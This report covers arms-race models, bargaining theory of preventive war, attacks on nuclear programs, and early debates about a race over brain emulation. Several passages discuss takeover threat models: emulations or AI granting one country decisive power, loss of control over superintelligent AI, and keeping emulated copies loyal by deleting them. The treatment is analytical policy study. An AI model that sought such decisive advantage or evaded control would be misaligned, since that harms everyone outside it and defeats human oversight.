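Here x and y are the armaments of the two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The first term in each equation represents fear, which makes a country arm faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l measure how strongly each country reacts. The second term represents fatigue and expense, which slow a country's arming more as its own armaments grow. The last terms, g and h, represent grievances, and are positive if a country is dissatisfied with the other and negative if it is content.

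The race settles at a fixed level if αβ is greater than kl, which means that fatigue outweighs fear. If kl is greater, the race has no stable level. A modest increase in how strongly two countries react to each other can therefore turn a stable race into a runaway one. Suppose that α and β are both 1 and that g and h are both 10. If k and l are both 0.5, each country ends up with 20 units of arms. If they are 0.9, each ends up with 100, and if they are 1.1, armaments grow without limit.

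If fear outweighs fatigue, even two countries without grievances will race once they have enough weapons. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness. A race over brain emulation could therefore start between governments that have no quarrel, as long as each reacts strongly enough to the other's progress.

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both alliances responded equally strongly to each other's arms and were equally restrained by the cost of their own, and he counted trade between them as negative armament. The four countries together spent £199 million in 1909, £205 million in 1910, £215 million in 1911, £239 million in 1912 and £289 million in 1913. He estimated that goodwill between the alliances would have offset about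 £195 million a year. The remainder, roughly £4, £10, £20, £44 and £94 million, about doubled each year, which is how a runaway arms race behaves in his equations.

The fit is striking, but Richardson drew his line through only four points. When he assumed instead that each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the equations always reached a stable point, so the result depends on what governments fear. The equations do not model the decision to go to war. Spending cannot double every year forever, but a race can stop because one side gives up, as Germany largely did in the naval race in 1912.

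### Whether arms races turn disputes into wars

Statistical work on the question began in earnest with Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see whether those that followed an arms race were more likely to become wars. To measure an arms race, he fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, estimated how fast it was rising just before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates. He found a very large difference, as the table shows.

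| Study | Wars among disputes that followed an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Critics soon found problems with Wallace's work. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so a very fast buildup by one could count as a race even if the other was hardly arming. He also counted each pair of countries in a world war as a separate dispute, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. Other researchers could not reproduce his index.

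Paul Diehl therefore repeated the test in a second article, *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Most of the effect disappeared. If arms races had made no difference, about two of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race would have become wars, so the remaining effect amounts to about one extra war.

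Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link every time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The figures in the table use Diehl's measure on a longer list of disputes involving major powers. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with about six expected if there were no link. If the disputes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000, but they are not fully independent because the same few countries appear repeatedly. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that were at war within five years.

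All three studies begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that prevented disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this by first identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 and then looking at what followed. In their data, arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, but only 13 of the 79 wars in the period came after an arms race.

A harder problem is that hostility could cause both the arming and the war. Two countries that expect to fight will buy weapons, and they may then fight for the same reasons they expected to. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers needed to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Later studies tried to do this by taking rivalry into account, but they disagree. Sample (2012) reported that buildups raised the risk of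 war between rivals and non-rivals alike. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found the risk mainly in rivalries that had already had many disputes.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser asks instead whether arming was a government's best option. If its situation required a buildup, arming was the right policy even if it provoked a war. If not, the buildup needlessly made the country less safe. A correlation between arms races and wars cannot distinguish these two cases, which call for opposite advice.

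More recent data weakens the idea that military spending by itself provokes wars. In *Military Spending and War* (2025), Benmelech and Monteiro studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a country raised its spending. Ten years after a 12 percent rise, the chance of conflict was lower by 2 percent of its average, almost entirely because civil wars were less likely. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct fighting. They found a decrease only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies, and that result is based on just 61 conflicts. Governments often arm because they expect trouble, so spending may do somewhat more to reduce conflict than these figures suggest.

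Based on this research, arms races between hostile states probably raise the risk that a dispute becomes a war, but by much less than Wallace thought. Nearly all of the studies measure military spending or troop numbers, though, and an emulation project could matter a great deal without showing up in a defense budget. If governments fought over emulation, the most likely reason would be fear of the capabilities a rival was about to gain.

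### Preventive war as a commitment problem

It is not obvious why that fear would lead to war. Suppose two countries quarrel over territory worth 1. Each would win a war with probability one half, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 0.2. Each can therefore expect 0.3 from war, and both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 0.3. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such bargains exist under very general conditions, and asked why governments sometimes fail to reach them.

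Fearon found two main reasons why countries fight instead of reaching a bargain. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and determination, and an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have a reason to break the bargain. Fearon put preventive war in the second category. A rival's growth alone is not enough to cause a war, because the rising state could promise to share its future gains, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

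A simple model shows how large the shift in power has to be. Two states share a benefit worth 1 in each period. A benefit in the next period is worth d times as much as the same benefit now, where d is slightly less than 1. If the declining state attacks now, it has probability p of winning and keeping the whole benefit from then on. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to p − s, where s is the size of the shift in power. War reduces its benefit by c in every period, for example through lasting destruction.

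An attack now gives it an average of p − c in each period, which adds up to

(p − c) / (1 − d).

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole benefit in the current period. After that, the rival is stronger and needs to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting, which is p − s − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p − s − c) / (1 − d).

The first amount is larger than the second, and the declining state attacks, if

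s > (1 − d)(1 − p + c) / d.

With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.078. War is worth 3 in total to the declining state. If that state expects to lose 5 percentage points, waiting can be worth up to 3.25, so a deal is possible. If it expects to lose 20 points, waiting is worth at most 1.9, so it would attack even if its rival gave up everything today. The formula applies as long as p − s is at least c. After a larger shift, the declining state would no longer be willing to fight, so its rival would not need to offer it anything. Waiting would then be worth at most 1, so with these numbers the declining state would attack before the shift.

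The threshold also depends on how suddenly the change comes. If d is 0.9 for a year, it is about 0.991 for a month, and the threshold falls to 0.006. A rival that will gain one percentage point next month can offer only one month's benefit in compensation, which is too little. A sudden arrival of emulation would therefore be much harder to bargain over than a gradual one.

The cost of war can remove the motive to attack. If c is 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, an attack is worth less than nothing, and the declining state does better to accept any shift. The threat of nuclear retaliation has this effect between nuclear powers. It does not remove the motive for sabotage, because a state that plants a computer worm or sets fire to a laboratory risks little if the victim cannot prove who was responsible or does not think the damage is worth a nuclear war. Proposals to sabotage AI projects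 rely on the same reasoning. The model assumes, however, that the worst possible outcome is to receive nothing. A government that expected its rival to conquer it, or to find a way to disarm its nuclear forces, might consider falling behind worse than that and accept a much higher risk.

The model also assumes that the shift in power happens whatever governments do. In a race for emulation, the shift would come from a project that a government could slow or share. If the government could prove that it had done so, s might fall below the threshold, and peace would be possible again. An agreement to slow or share the project has to take effect before the shift, while both sides can still enforce it, and it requires inspections that the weaker side trusts.

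*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligent AI and concludes that the commitment problem is the more serious one. The argument would have the same structure for brain emulation.

### What governments know about a rival's progress

The discussion so far has assumed that the declining state knows exactly what its rival is doing. *Known Unknowns*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), models what happens when it does not. In the model, a state decides whether to start a weapons program, which its adversary may not detect. If the adversary would always detect the program, the threat of attack deters the state from starting it, and there is no war. If the program could stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone.

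Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely their targets are to have no weapons program. The threat of an effective attack deters most countries that would otherwise start a program, but the attacker cannot tell which countries have been deterred, so it may attack one that has. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Suppose, in the simple model above, that a finished program would shift power by 0.3 and the declining state thinks there is a probability q that the program exists. The expected shift is 0.3q, which exceeds the threshold of 0.078 once q is above about 26 percent. A government using these numbers would attack even if it thought its rival probably had no such program. Suspicions about emulation would be hard to dispel, because a data center looks much the same whatever it runs.

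Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that governments should reveal their progress. That can be a mistake if the danger is an accident instead of an attack. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled two states that are developing a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each state has a certain level of research ability and chooses how much of it to give up for the sake of safety. What remains is its performance in the race. The probability that the first state wins is

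e^(mA) / (e^(mA) + e^(mB)),

where A and B are the performance of the two states and m is what the authors call decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. If A is ahead by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55 percent when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20.

Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety a little gives a state a much better chance of winning. Information has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, since the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope, but states that learn they are close will cut safety to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer if both states know each other's ability than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is high, this openness can be more dangerous. In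 the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes when m is about 6. The race is safest when neither state knows even its own ability, though no government could arrange that.

The paper illustrates the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The case fits a model of secrecy, although it shows more about how many missiles the Americans built than about whether they neglected safety.

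Early brain emulation research probably has low decisiveness, because nobody knows which gaps in neuroscience matter most and extra effort may achieve nothing. Decisiveness would rise once researchers had emulated a small mammal and had mainly scanning and computing left to do. A government that then opened its laboratories to prevent a mistaken attack might also show its rival that the two were nearly level, and encourage both to skip tests.

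### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest historical parallel to an attack on an emulation project is an attack on a nuclear program. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The danger was highest when the two countries had fought before, when the target was a strict dictatorship, and when their foreign policies conflicted. A program that shifts the balance of power is therefore not usually enough to provoke an attack. The attacker also has to expect the worst from the country that will own the weapon. The bargaining model predicts this only if some states fear the same shift more than others do.

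The attacks have a mixed record. In 1943 Norwegian commandos and then American bombers damaged a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. Germany had no serious bomb program by then, so the raids had little to delay.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm program, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which it could do in buildings that were easier to hide. A decade later it was getting close to a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections afterward stopped it. The raid clearly did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, although many people have cited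 it as a model of successful prevention. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

Israel had more lasting success in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor under construction in eastern Syria. Syria did not rebuild it, and a civil war began there four years later. The reactor was a single large target that Syria had relied on North Korean help to build, so Syria could not easily start again.

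Sabotage has also delayed a rival's program, though not for long. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. The attack did not lead to war, as one would expect of an operation that was cheap and easy to deny.

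The largest test began on June 13, 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and military bases and killed several leading nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States bombed three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years.

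Part of the disagreement was about what had survived. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterward, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could not find out where it was, because Iran suspended cooperation and kept them out of the bombed sites. The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment but left other governments knowing less about the program than before. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, that uncertainty makes another attack more likely. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel began a second, much larger one and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

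An emulation project would be vulnerable in some of the same ways while it depended on a few scanning centers and specialists. After the first success, it would be much harder to stop. Uranium is heavy and inspectors can sometimes trace it, but the owner of a working emulation could store copies in several countries before an attacker knew it existed.

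## The first arguments about a race for emulation, 1994 to 2008

Research on arms races suggests that governments would be most likely to fight over emulation if the first success brought a large, sudden gain in power. Robin Hanson, an American economist, began to work out the size of that gain in 1994. In November 2008 he argued about it online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and two other writers joined in. They disagreed about how far ahead the first project would be and whether governments would have to treat the technology as a weapon.

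### What cheap copies would do to an economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the futurist magazine Extropy, Hanson (1994) called emulations "uploads". He assumed that computers would become powerful enough to run a brain before programmers could write software as capable as a person. Human skill would then still be scarce when the first emulations arrived, so anyone who could copy it cheaply would have a lot to sell.

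His example is an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having copies. A lender offers to pay for a computer to run a new copy, which would repay the loan out of its wages. The lawyer agrees as long as the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and a copy needs $5 an hour to cover its computer, its loan and a life it finds tolerable. Lenders have a reason to pay for more copies until the wage falls close to $5. Most emulations might refuse to live like that, but a few who accepted could fill much of the profession with their copies.

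Hanson expected wages to collapse but total wealth to grow. People who owned shares in the companies that lent to emulations could gain more from the shares than they lost in wages. He was writing about individuals, but the same reasoning can be applied to countries. If a country owned no part of the emulation industry, its workers' skills would lose most of their value while the profits went abroad.

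Hanson also argued that the first few emulations would have a strong advantage over latecomers if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an emulation, or if computers were already cheap enough to run the earliest emulations very fast. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then do almost all the world's work. This advantage grows the longer the technology takes to arrive, because computers keep getting cheaper. If their price halves every two years, a ten-year delay lets the first owner start 32 times as many copies for the same money. Hanson therefore opposed attempts to delay uploading. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop it anyway, and the change would be more sudden and more likely to cause military instability.

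Beyond that, Hanson saw "no clear military implications." Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, but he regarded this as one more case of labor getting cheaper, which did not show whether attacking would become cheaper relative to defending, or how fast a country could build up its forces. He probably underrated timing. If one country gets cheap labor a year before a rival does, it also gets cheap weapons designers and code-breakers a year earlier.

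He also argued that groups seldom fight when they live mixed together. Short people do not rise up against tall people, for example, partly because they have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. Hanson meant this as a reason to let emulations live and work among ordinary people. The argument offers little reassurance about emulations that rival governments keep in separate, secret data centers.

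### How far ahead the first project would be

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and comments from their 2008 debate. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Hanson brought up emulation in a post called *Emulations Go Foom* because it was the kind of machine intelligence he understood best.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to make an emulation once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought most would fail within a decade. When one of them produced a sane, cooperative emulation, even a very expensive one, investors would pour money into the race. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to make an emulation, so he thought competitors could copy the successful one without starting over. He doubted the leader would be much more than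 a year ahead.

The leader would then have to make its emulation cheap. Hanson thought engineers would quickly cut the cost by several orders of magnitude and then find further savings much harder, with most of the gains coming from many small improvements. Different projects might be the first to build a working emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make one really cheap.

Hanson's precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better computer tools to build still better ones. He foresaw many of these tools, but his team never pulled ahead of the industry. Hanson concluded that the leading country in emulation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but could hardly take it over without a cartel or a strong world government behind it.

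Carl Shulman, who set out his views at more length in a paper two years later, thought Hanson had overlooked who would do the research. At some point the project can run an emulation of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's wages. From then on it does not need to recruit anyone, and only the supply of computers limits the size of its staff. Shulman described the result with three quantities: s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving the design so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

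ds/dt = h × e,

where e itself rises with s, because research makes emulations more efficient.

How large an advantage a one-year lead gives depends on how quickly e rises with s. Suppose e rises in proportion to s, and the project has just enough hardware to double its knowledge every year. If a government then provides ten times as much hardware, the doubling time falls to about five weeks, and after a year each computer can run about 1,000 times as many researchers. If e rises only with the square root of s, the same hardware lets each computer run about 4.5 times as many after a year. A one-year lead would be enormous in the first case but not in the second. Nobody can measure which case is closer to the truth until working emulations exist.

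Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. If an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100, an owner who uses the engineer in-house gives up $100 an hour in rent. Anyone else would pay the same amount, so the owner has no special advantage in research. Miller, the fourth participant, added that a lagging firm with good prospects could raise the money it needed to catch up.

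Shulman answered that the owner would not want to rent out its emulations, because it would risk losing sole control of the design, and the law protects such secrets poorly. If it kept the emulations to itself, it would earn a far higher return on research than anyone else. Lenders would also hesitate to finance a project that a government might seize, or that might become too powerful for any court to enforce repayment.

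Shulman's argument is stronger than Hanson's when applied to countries. Hanson's calculation works if rivals can hire the same labor at the market price, but a government that wanted a military lead would not rent its emulations to an opponent's weapons laboratory at any price. Even a company interested only in profit would have a reason to limit how many emulations it rented out, because renting out more would lower the price of all of them.

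### Why governments would step in

Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood brain emulation would leave it in private hands. According to Hanson, it would push wages below what people need to live on, and Shulman thought it would also upset the military balance. He thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to let them control emulation. A firm that expected the government to take control might hide its success. It could have fast emulations write music, books and computer games, sell them online without saying who made them, and spend the money on more computers.

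In Shulman's worst case, a country with a large share of the world's computers develops emulation in a secret national project, scans only people it trusts, and gives them control of its robots and weapons. Other countries could not attack it without starting a nuclear war. Its emulations would do billions of person-years of research and then extend its power over the rest of the planet. Shulman did not think this was inevitable. He argued that a race for so much power would be unstable unless countries agreed to treaties with inspections or trusted the motives of whoever was ahead, and he preferred treaties.

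Hanson called these comments "crazy paranoid rants." He said nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while firms and nations would adopt emulation for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way to produce things. He added that war had become rare, and that Shulman was imagining choices made by people who expected war. Miller replied that war is rare because its losses usually outweigh its gains, and that people fight readily when the gains are larger. He pointed out that more than a third of men die in warfare among the Yanomamö of the Amazon.

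Each side has a historical precedent. Britain sold dreadnoughts abroad, while the United States kept its atomic research secret. An emulation project would be more like the atomic one, because its design would be easier to hide than a battleship's. Even so, Hanson expected many leaks, and Shulman conceded that Soviet sympathizers had leaked the Manhattan Project's secrets, although the project had kept them from the Nazis.

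### A lead of one day

In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky considered how much a very short lead could matter. He imagined countries racing to develop emulation when engineers could already build tiny, extremely fast computers atom by atom. One country gets working emulations a day before the others, whose emulations still have seizures and memory faults. The leader's emulations start out running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain, so they do about a year's thinking in an hour. They use it to reach a speed-up of 100,000. In the next hour they do more than ten years' thinking, and they may reach a speed-up of a million.

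The value of the same one-day lead varies enormously with the speed-up.

| Speed-up | How long each emulation thinks in one day |
|---|---|
| One hundredth of human speed | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 1 day |
| 100 | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 27 years |
| 100,000 | 274 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,738 years |

Yudkowsky accepted that the scenario would not happen if emulation arrived while computers were still slow. At a hundredth of human speed, even a one-year lead would give each emulation less than four days of thinking. He did not expect it to happen with fast computers either, because he thought somebody with such computers would build a dangerous AI first.

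He argued more broadly that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and production. When a laboratory today announces a battery that is 50 percent better, companies need years to build factories for it, so rivals have time to respond. Emulations could use a better program immediately. At a speed-up of 10,000, a country that found an improvement 50 minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of thinking time to look for the next one. Countries could stay level by publishing every improvement, but each would have to trust the others not to hide a trick that made their emulations ten times faster.

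Hanson answered with *Dreams of Autarky*, which drew on an essay he wrote in 1999. He argued that people who write about the future imagine small, self-sufficient groups, but that innovation in one part of the world depends on innovation everywhere else. Separate projects may well share most of their progress in ordinary times, but they would have less reason to during a race between hostile governments. A government that already owned enough fast computers would also need little from outside while its lead lasted.

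### Miller's expensive first emulation

Yudkowsky's race ends in a surprise, but the economist James Miller thought everyone would see it coming. His *Billion Dollar Bots* starts from the fact that better hardware can make up for worse software, so somebody with enough money could run an emulation years before it was practically useful. Miller expected people to do this for the prestige, even at a large loss.

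His example is a group with $300 million that rents spare computing capacity at off-peak times instead of buying a computer. This gives it the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours. The emulation runs at a tenth of human speed, so running it for the full 1,000 hours produces 100 hours' worth of human thinking, and each of those hours costs $3 million.

No employer would pay that, but everybody would know the price was going to fall. To compete with a worker who earns $30 an hour, the price would have to fall by a factor of 100,000. With computing costs halving every two years, this would take about 33 years. If engineers could also make the software 1,000 times more efficient, roughly what Hanson expected, it would take about 13 years. These rates are illustrative, but at rates like them, a demonstration could come long before emulations changed the balance of power.

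Miller thought governments would use that time to race, spending trillions of dollars on their own versions of the Manhattan Project once it was obvious that cheap emulations were coming. In *Seq Rerun Billion Dollar Bots*, a later discussion of the post, a commenter described a book that applied a darker version of the argument to AI. In that version, a nuclear power might launch a nuclear attack if it believed, even mistakenly, that it had to stop a hostile country from completing an AI able to improve itself very rapidly.

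The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 is the best historical test of Miller's prediction, because it was a laboratory result with no immediate use. Britain and the United States had serious bomb programs within three years, but Germany never made a serious effort and the Soviet program stayed small until Hiroshima. This history suggests that some governments would respond to an expensive demonstration of emulation, while others would wait until a rival had something that worked. Politicians would, however, find a first emulation easier to understand than nuclear fission, because they could talk to it.

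### Miller's dilemma between the United States and China

Miller described the race that would follow as a prisoner's dilemma. The American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that everyone slow down and make sure that emulations were friendly to people. But each would be better off taking big risks to win, whatever the other did. Miller gave no numbers, so the ones in this table are illustrative. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

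| | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China goes slowly, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by going slowly. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by going slowly. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had gone slowly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines a prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the dilemma to arms buildups.

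Trust does not help in a single round of this game, because the United States would race even if it were certain that China would not. Trust can help if the two countries expect to face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did last time. If each goes slowly until the other races, and then races forever, going slowly is worthwhile with these payoffs as long as the chance of another round is above one third. An ordinary rivalry would easily meet that condition, but a country that expected victory to give it a decisive strategic advantage would not expect another round.

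Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the Americans could take their time, but he doubted it because China was growing so fast. When Hanson objected that nobody needed to see it as a race, Miller suggested that Hanson consider what John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had favored a first strike on the Soviet Union, would have done.

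The dilemma explains why both countries would hurry and take risks with the emulations themselves. For one to attack the other, it would also have to expect to lose the race and to find the loss intolerable.

### Hanson's reply that such a race fulfills itself

Hanson replied in *Total Tech Wars*, published a week after Miller's post. He argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. A total war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists." If one side believes that its opponent wants total victory, it will refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent at home, and put everything into getting ahead, which gives its opponent good reason to do the same.

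He acknowledged that emulation was the largest technological disruption he could foresee, and that large disruptions frighten whoever is ahead. Suppose one country leads another by 10 points on some measure of strength, and a new technology will shift the gap by a random amount. If the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 5 points, the weaker country has about a 2 percent chance of overtaking the stronger one. If it is 20 points, the chance is about 31 percent. So the stronger country has reason to worry about a big new technology even if its rival is not especially good at it.

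Hanson answered that this is true of all big technologies, and that people who expect emulation to cause a war have to show why it is different. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races. They are bad at choosing which races to enter, and they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. The British overestimate of German shipbuilding in 1909 and the American fear of a German bomb both fit this pattern. Hanson also warned that careless talk about a war over emulation could help start one, since governments might take it as evidence of what their rivals believed.

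A second game shows how his argument differs from Miller's. Each of two countries can either share its work on emulation or race. If both share, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| | Other country shares | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

The only difference from Miller's game, apart from the name of the cooperative choice, is that a lone racer gets 3 instead of 5. A country now prefers to share if it thinks the other will share, and to race if it thinks the other will race. If p is the probability that the other country shares, sharing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth

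3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Sharing is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above two thirds. If both governments put the chance at 70 percent, both share, and each gets 4. If something lowers their estimate to 60 percent, both race and each gets 2, even though the technology hasn't changed. Each then takes the other's behavior as proof that it was right to be suspicious. In this game a speech or a mistaken intelligence report can start a race, and an inspection can prevent one by restoring confidence.

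### Which game fits emulation

Yudkowsky thought that whether one competitor could dominate depended on the technology, not on how people talked about it. If progress is smooth, he argued, nobody can dominate even if the competitors share nothing. If it is somewhat steep, one of them will pull ahead unless they share, and only in this case can a prophecy be self-fulfilling. If it has cliffs, one discovery gives its owner the option of taking over, however much everyone has shared before. He thought progress in nanotechnology was steep and progress in AI had cliffs. Hanson asked for an argument that any technology had such cliffs, and said he had not yet heard one.

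In the second game, the choice between these views depends on the payoff to a lone racer. If that payoff is T and the other numbers stay the same, sharing is the better choice when p is above 2/(6 − T). That threshold is 50 percent if T is 2, 67 percent if T is 3, and 80 percent if T is 3.5. If T is above 4, no amount of trust makes sharing the better choice, and the game is Miller's prisoner's dilemma.

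Fear of war can lower T. Suppose winning alone would be worth 6 if nobody interfered, but an attack by the losing side would leave the winner with −4. If the chance of an attack is w, racing alone is worth 6 − 10w. At a 10 percent chance of attack it is worth 5, as in Miller's game, and at 30 percent it is worth 3, as in the second one. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a race for superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma, their name for a game of the second kind, because racing risks war and loss of control over the AI. But the threat of attack restrains a country only if it expects others to find out about its project. A government that thought it could finish in secret would put w lower, and T would therefore be higher.

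Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which two states each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level and do not greatly fear a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear it more, both prefer a joint pause, but each may still race out of distrust. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. The model is somewhat discouraging for emulation. A copy of a sane and well-known person probably seems less likely to escape control than an unfamiliar AI, so governments would have one less reason to hold back.

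The risk also depends on which part of the technology matures last. Hanson thought the transition could be fairly smooth if scanning and brain models were ready well before computers became cheap. Emulations would then replace workers gradually as running them became cheaper, and a short lead would be worth little. But he conceded that if computers were already cheap, a group that found the last missing piece of the brain model could gain enormous wealth, and that a group which believed it was at war might turn this into an overwhelming military advantage. If Schons is right that the main obstacle today is a lack of data about living brains, not slow computers, this more dangerous order is more likely. Miller's prediction of a long warning would also be weaker, because an emulation that had to wait for data might be affordable from the start.

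Miller's prisoner's dilemma does not fit his own assumptions about the early years. An emulation that costs $3 million for an hour of thought gives its owner prestige but hardly any power, so a country would lose little by sharing its work and finding out whether its rival did the same. The second game describes that period better. As the cost fell toward ordinary wages, a lead of a few months would be worth more and more, and T could rise above 4. Governments that waited until then to negotiate would be playing Miller's game, and they would race even if they completely trusted each other's promises.

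## Arguments of 2010 on loyal copies, attack and inspection

The 2008 debate was mostly about how large a lead the first country would have. In his 2010 paper, Shulman considered how the emulations in that country would behave, and whether the threat of retaliation would still restrain it. The paper is about superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to serve shared aims. He presented the argument at Oxford that January in the seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), where he compared superorganisms to social insects.

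### Copies that stay loyal

Copies of an emulation that has passed a loyalty test all start out loyal, but a code-breaker who was loyal in January might be disillusioned by June. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy runs long enough to become disloyal. If a job required new knowledge, one copy could learn it, and the employer would save that copy's state and start later copies from it.

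Few people would volunteer for this, but an employer would need only a few. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her commitments. Other volunteers might not regard deletion as death. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The question is harder for an emulation, because a deleted copy leaves behind other copies who do not remember its last day.

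Willing copies would also be more productive. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best, delete the rest, and repeat the process with those it kept. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but the few that helped could go into every later copy. If emulations refused deletion, each failed experiment would keep occupying a computer.

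### National bans under pressure

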